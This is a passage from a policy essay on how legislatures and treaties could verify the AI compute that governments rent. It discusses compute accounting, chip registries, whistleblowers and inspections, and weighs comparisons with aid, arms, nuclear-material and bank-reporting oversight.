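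Sensors could keep measuring after the inspector leaves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe "compute accounting", in which a verifier estimates the total work that chips have done and checks whether the declared jobs explain it. The basic formula is:

Operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

For example, if a server uses 10 kilowatt-hours (36 million joules) and does 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, it has done about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. If the customer's declared jobs needed only half of that, the server may also have been doing other work.

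Energy is easy to measure, but the number of operations per joule depends on the type of job, the chip's speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. That variation alone would use up much of the 2.5 percent margin in the example. Chip-hours are easier to count than operations, and Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters on each server's power supply might be enough.

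Another device, a network tap, would record samples of the data passing between chips. A verifier could then check whether the traffic fits the job the customer declared. The most thorough version would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips. A tap is also useless if the data are encrypted and the verifier has no key.

Chips could provide the most precise evidence, for example by keeping a secure log of their work. Some existing chips have security features that could help. But a verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that lack strong enough protection. Nvidia's new location software provides a simpler chip-based signal, but it doesn't identify the user.

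Keeping errors small may require a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. A legislature that only wants to check its own ministries could avoid most of this expense by inspecting the few data centres that serve them.

### What insiders can add

Of the sources in the table, only people can readily name a secret customer. Many employees, including salespeople, engineers and accountants, could know about a large government account. The Guardian had such sources in the Microsoft case.

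Baker and colleagues propose learning from staff through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. They expect a government to watch its employees closely, so they suggest that relevant staff make regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. If everyone goes and every visit is the same length, a whistleblower's visit will not stand out.

It is hard to know how reliably employees would reveal a secret account. A provider could restrict knowledge of a classified account to a few people with security clearances, and AI may reduce that number as it takes over more of the work. An auditor shouldn't treat silence from employees as evidence that no secret account exists.

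### Proposals for international agreements

Several groups have designed combinations of these checks for a future treaty on advanced AI, under which rival states would need to know that the others were keeping their promises. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals. This is how many include each of the most relevant measures:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
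| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite images | 6 |
| Monitoring of power use | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Reports on compute use | 5 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |
| Know-your-customer checks by compute providers | 2 |

Most of the proposals concentrate on chips and buildings, and few would require providers to check who their customers are. That makes sense for a treaty that limits what anyone in a country may do with AI, because inspectors need to stop a banned training run whether a ministry or a start-up is responsible. But even if such a treaty worked well, a parliament could learn very little from it about how much compute its own government rents.

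Financial intelligence could fill part of that gap by using payment records, such as banks' reports of suspicious transfers, to find people who are secretly buying chips or compute. The registers that connected Alibaba's subsidiary Apex with Megaspeed show how useful a payment record can be. Financial investigators with legal powers could presumably find many more such records, but they would still miss donated credits and shared machines, which may involve no payment.

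One of the strictest proposals is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require states to accept continuous checks at declared chip clusters, including on-site inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues compare this with existing rules for private industry, such as the requirement that government inspectors be present when American meat plants slaughter animals.

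The draft would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Two other proposals would regulate machines that can do 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per second, equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively. All three limits are far below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so states would depend heavily on registries, inspections and insiders to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner hid it.

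Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Ideally, each could detect a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. This is also a good principle for tracking government compute, but it works only if the layers are independent. A power sensor and a network tap might both fail if the same technician installed them.

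Some parts of these systems already work. Researchers have shown that satellite images can give useful estimates of large sites, and investigators have followed chips through sales and customs records. US financial regulators have long rewarded whistleblowers. The devices on or near chips are much less advanced. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many had yet to be built or seriously tested, and they expected people to be able to get round them until researchers made substantial progress. Auditors can already plan an inspection, but they can't yet buy a complete system for compute accounting.

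### Secrecy and outside auditors

Governments have good reason to worry about letting outsiders measure their computers. A sensor might contain a hidden transmitter. An inspector could learn where the military keeps its most important machines, and even a figure for total computing power could show a rival how fast a country is expanding its AI capacity. Companies have similar worries about their models and customers.

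Baker and colleagues answer the concern about sensors by proposing simple, published designs that both sides have examined. The data centre's owner could scan every device and take a random sample apart. Inspectors would read the data on site while the owner's staff watch, as nuclear inspectors already do. These precautions could work between two governments with plenty of time and money, but they seem excessive for an ordinary public auditor, who can learn most of what matters from a rack count and a customer list.

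A third-party auditor could also keep the detailed figures secret. The provider would show the auditor its full customer list and let the auditor count the chips. The auditor would then publish only whether the count matched the list and the size of the smallest missing account the check could have detected. Without that size, readers might take a match as proof that nothing was missing, even though a margin of error of 15,000 chips could hide the accounts of several ministries.

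Megaspeed and Microsoft both chose the law firms that examined them. Such firms may do honest work, but a client can limit the questions they ask. An auditor that a legislature appoints and pays would be more credible.

Publishing totals is a simpler compromise. In the invented example, the provider could report 92,000 chips for private customers and 5,000 for all government customers, without naming the ministry. Anyone could then compare the total of 97,000 with the building's power use. If the ministry were the building's only government customer, the provider would have to combine figures from several sites to keep the ministry's share secret.

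None of these compromises will satisfy a government that wants to hide a whole data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse such political and legal obstacles, but they recognise that these could defeat verification before any technical limit does. Even a secret site needs chips, though, and unless the government can make its own, some manufacturer will have a record of selling them. A legislature could ask its auditor to start with those sales, which would give an upper limit on the number of chips in the site without requiring anyone to reveal its location.

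## Where comparisons with other procurement fail

Proposals for tracking compute often borrow from existing systems for tracking aid, weapons, uranium or money. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a system modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It would combine customer checks for cloud access with tracking of critical components and physical audits of data centres. But each existing system relies on features of the thing it tracks, and rented compute lacks some of those features.

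### Aid: donors who publish

A government may leave aid it receives out of its accounts, but the donor still has to explain the spending to its own taxpayers, so researchers can often find it in the donor's data. Similarly, it seems that a cloud provider could publish records of the compute that a ministry fails to record.

Relying on suppliers to disclose the compute they provide, as donors disclose aid, is most realistic for gifts. The companies that gave compute to the Genesis Mission announced it themselves, presumably because they wanted the credit, as donors do. A company that sells compute doesn't answer to taxpayers, and it treats its prices and customers as commercial secrets. The customer may want secrecy too. Ministries have sometimes hidden aid from their own finance ministries, but they couldn't stop the donor from publishing it. An intelligence agency can put a confidentiality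 clause in its cloud contract so that neither side publishes anything.

Supporters of publication may reply that governments can require it. Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark make their aid contractors publish project data, according to Tilley. The requirement clearly affected Chemonics, a large American contractor, which published data on ten British-funded projects worth $83 million but on none of its far larger American work.

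A requirement like this needs enforcement, since another of Britain's contractors published data covering only about a fifth of its contracts. It also has to come from someone who wants the information. Britain imposed it on companies spending British money abroad, but a ministry that rents compute for itself negotiates its own contract. The legislature or the finance ministry would therefore have to impose the requirement on the ministry as well as the provider.

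### Arms: serial numbers and visits

The United States keeps checking on some weapons for years after delivering them. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes two levels of monitoring for weapons the government itself supplies. US officials in each recipient country must look at one or more American-supplied items every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. For the most sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, they must inspect the storage site every year and check the serial numbers against a list. One official also checked missile containers for broken seals, which could be a sign of tampering.

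Under a separate programme, Blue Lantern, the State Department checks defence exports before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that just under a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavourable results. Because officials concentrate on suspicious exports, this share isn't the rate of misuse among all arms exports.

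The argument for applying this model to compute is that using a chip remotely gives much the same benefit as owning it. Tan notes that bills on remote access treat it as equivalent to a physical shipment. But an arms inspector can find a missile by visiting its user, while a visit to a ministry that rents compute will turn up only office computers and login details, because the chips are in a company's building, possibly in another country. The only customs record dates from when the chips were first imported.

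Inspecting the chips in a data centre doesn't show who has used them. Suppose an inspector finds 1,000 chips, returns a year later and finds the same 1,000 serial numbers. Nobody has diverted a chip, but the chips could have supplied 8.76 million chip-hours to anyone during that year.

Even for weapons, the checks reveal little about use. Inspectors can count the missiles that are left, but they can't tell from the count where the others were fired. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect whether recipients used weapons for unauthorised purposes.

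Inspectors' access is another weakness, especially in wartime. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined the annual checks on sensitive weapons. As of November 2024, officials had kept up with only 44 percent of the items available for inspection, according to the Dayton Daily News. Defense News (2025) reports that the auditors blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. In Ukraine, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that even revised procedures for a war zone allowed only limited checks of serial numbers. Those procedures let the recipient count its own weapons and report the result, so the check has little independence, much like a cloud provider's report on its own sales.

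The records also have to reach the legislature. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by recipients of American weapons, and officials had learned of 12 of them from news or social media. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and couldn't show GAO that it had decided whether most of the others needed reporting. A register of government compute could also fail to inform legislators if the agency that keeps it decides what to pass on to them.

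Defenders of the arms model can point out that chips, unlike compute, are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking each chip's unique identifier at the data centre, then comparing the site's electricity use with what those chips should draw to detect any others. This would establish a useful upper limit on the compute a provider could have supplied. Renting also has an advantage over selling, because the provider keeps the equipment and can close an account within minutes, whereas an exporter can't easily take back a missile.

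### Nuclear material: balancing a stock

Nuclear inspectors rely on a simple sum, which they calculate for each facility over a set period:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 480 kg left. If inspectors measure 478.5 kg, they have 1.5 kg to explain, which may be measurement error or theft. Cameras and seals help show that nobody has moved the material between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

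Nuclear material accounting works because uranium persists. If inspectors make a mistake in March, they can weigh the material again in April. A chip-hour is gone once the hour is over, whether or not anybody used it, so there is no closing stock to measure, and counting chips in April can't correct a false log from March. The comparison appeals to people who want to track compute because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, nuclear material and AI chips can both be counted, are expensive and come from a small number of suppliers.

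Iran stopped admitting inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites after the attacks of June 2025. By November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA (2025) had warned that the longer such a gap lasted, the greater the risk that it could not give assurance about the material. But if Iran readmits the inspectors, they can weigh whatever uranium it shows them and find out how much is missing. An auditor shut out of a data centre for the same 17 months could return, find every chip in place and still have no independent measure of the chip-hours used.

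The trained model does persist and, unlike uranium, it can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in under half an hour. The agency can then run the copy on other machines long after its cloud contract has ended. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research suggesting that the size of leading models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, but that is little help when the agency is entitled to the model.

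Nuclear work can also leave particles that inspectors can detect by wiping surfaces, even at undeclared sites. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

The best defence of the nuclear model comes from Baker and colleagues, whose compute accounting balances chip-hours instead of kilograms. In its simplest form, the sum would be:

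Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared use − idle time

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If customers' declared jobs account for 6.9 million and sensors confirm that 200,000 were idle, 100,000 remain unexplained. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours would allow about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, far too little to train a leading model. The auditor can therefore rule out a large secret training run there without knowing exactly how those hours were used.

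This is a good answer to the objection that compute doesn't persist, as long as the auditor measures while the chips are running. But it covers only the clusters the auditor knows about, and it requires the government's permission. The IAEA has the same weakness. When it lost access in Iran, it turned to satellite images and saw vehicles and other activity at the sites, but could not confirm the purpose of that activity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

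A government may also fear how inspectors' findings will be used. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran twice followed IAEA findings. A state that expects its data centres to be targeted in a war has a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

### Banking: customer checks and reports

Banks must identify their customers and the owners of the companies they deal with, and report suspicious activity to the government. US banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing about them looks suspicious. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes similar customer checks for cloud providers, starting with customers who use enough compute to train a leading model. Heim and colleagues also compare cloud providers to banks, because both stand between a regulator and the activity it wants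 to oversee.

Bank reports depend on payments, so they may miss donated compute. A rule for cloud providers could cover it by setting the threshold in chip-hours or FLOP, since providers meter use covered by credits as well as paid use. The rule would still miss compute that doesn't pass through a provider, such as a machine in the government's own building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also identifies this limitation.

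A payment also reveals little about its purpose. A bank that sees a ministry pay $3 million to a cloud company can't tell whether the money is for email or for training a model. Banks can often spot suspicious activity without knowing the purpose of a payment, by looking for behaviour that doesn't fit the customer, such as a corner shop that deposits $200,000 in cash every week. But a cloud provider would have no reason to suspect a defence ministry that rents 5,000 chips, because the ministry is a genuine customer with the budget to do so. The cash report is therefore a better model for tracking government compute than the suspicious activity report, because it covers every transaction above a threshold.

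Thresholds can encourage evasion, however. Some bank customers began to split their cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold, and Congress made this a crime. A cloud customer could split a training run in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, the developer could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

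Intermediaries can hide the real customer in both industries. GAO reports that most US jurisdictions don't require companies to disclose their real owners when they form or afterwards. A provider may therefore have no public register to check whether a small company is renting chips for somebody else.

### How well bank reporting works

The best evidence for the system comes from the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects the banks' reports. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that fiscal year. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, found at least one financial report linked to the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened. Among the FBI's active investigations, the share linked to such reports ranged from 15.1 percent for international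 terrorism to 47.6 percent for organised drug crime.

A link between a report and a case doesn't prove that the report helped. With more than 20 million cash reports a year, many people who handle cash will have one, guilty or not. A stricter test is whether a report started the case, and only 11.7 percent of the IRS investigations began that way. So the reports seem much more useful for adding detail about a known suspect than for finding a new one.

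Most reports that banks file are probably never used. Banks filed roughly 167 million cash transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them in FinCEN's search system (RegReport, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024). Suspicious activity reports may be more useful, but not by much. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* cites an Italian study in which one report in 16 added something relevant to an existing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new investigation. The study also found that accuracy appeared to fall as banks filed more, perhaps because banks file many reports defensively, since they get into trouble for failing to report but seldom for reporting too much.

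Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) and found no evidence that money laundering was declining or becoming harder, although they agreed that the system helps police pursue criminal organisations. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, has itself found that countries with strong compliance don't necessarily have less illegal activity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The 2023 know-your-customer proposal cites an estimate that financial companies worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance in 2022.

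One problem is that banks profit from the customers they are supposed to police. Nearly every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has paid fines for money-laundering violations, and studies have found that the fines do little or no harm to share prices, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. Cloud providers with large government contracts have the same conflict of interest.

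Penalties can work, though. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. If a law requires reports on government compute but sets no penalty, compliance will probably be low, as it was among banks before 1985.

Supporters of customer checks for compute argue, with good reason, that their scheme would avoid the many useless reports that bank reporting generates. FinCEN receives filings from about 335,000 institutions. Only a small number of providers can rent out thousands of AI chips at once, and few public bodies need that many, so an auditor could read every report. Counting a government's compute is also a more modest aim than reducing crime. An auditor needs little more than searchable records, which bank reporting does produce.

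### A finer meter, owned by the seller

Cloud providers measure what they sell in far more detail than aid donors or arms exporters do. A donor's database may record drug shipments with one line per project, and an inspector may check a missile once a year, but a cloud provider records usage hourly or more often. According to the 2023 know-your-customer proposal, a provider can therefore easily calculate at least an upper limit on a customer's FLOP.

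The cloud provider owns the meter that records how much compute a customer uses, just as a petrol station owns its pumps. Governments send inspectors to test the pumps. An auditor could test a cloud meter in a similar way, by opening an ordinary account, renting eight chips for exactly ten hours and checking that the provider records 80 chip-hours. A few dozen such tests would cost very little. They would show whether the meter was accurate for ordinary accounts, but they wouldn't uncover an account that the provider had left out of its report.

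A meter inside the chip would be more independent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes this as still needing research, and estimates that the most important mechanisms of this kind would take six to eight years or longer to develop and deploy widely.

### Reports that arrive too late

A cluster of 15,000 B200s, the size Tencent rented, can do 10^26 FLOP in about three months. With 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, it would take about 29 days. The systems described above mostly work more slowly:

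- Donors' statistics reach the OECD's public database 18 months to two years late, as Tilley found.
- US officials check sensitive weapons once a year.
- IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, and before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily.
- US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it.

If a three-month training run ended in March 2027, statistics as slow as the aid data would reveal it between September 2028 and March 2029, when the agency could have been using the model for up to two years. Monthly inspections might catch the three-month run a third of the way through, but could miss the 29-day run.

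An inspector who has to stop a forbidden run can't wait as long for a report as an auditor tracing public money can, so the best time to report may be when the customer books the machines. Large customers often reserve capacity well in advance, and Tan describes contracts of five to seven years in Southeast Asia. Under the 2023 proposal, providers would carry out their checks before a customer reaches the threshold and keep watching for further purchases that would push the customer over it.

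### What carries over to rented compute

| Model | How it works | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | The donor publishes what the recipient leaves out of its accounts | Publication as a condition of the contract; announcements of gifts | A payer that answers to its own taxpayers and can publish without the recipient's consent |
| Arms | Officials follow an object by serial number, customs record and visits | Counting the provider's chips, which gives an upper limit; the provider's power to close an account | An object in the user's hands; a border crossing for each new user |
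| Nuclear material | Inspectors balance opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock | Balancing available chip-hours against declared use, with measurements taken at the time | A stock to measure again later; physical traces of forbidden work; a product that can't be copied |
| Banking | Banks identify customers and report large or suspicious transactions | Customer and ownership checks; automatic reports above a threshold in chip-hours; penalties for failing to report | A payment for every transfer; suspicion as a way to find government customers; coverage of machines outside the cloud |
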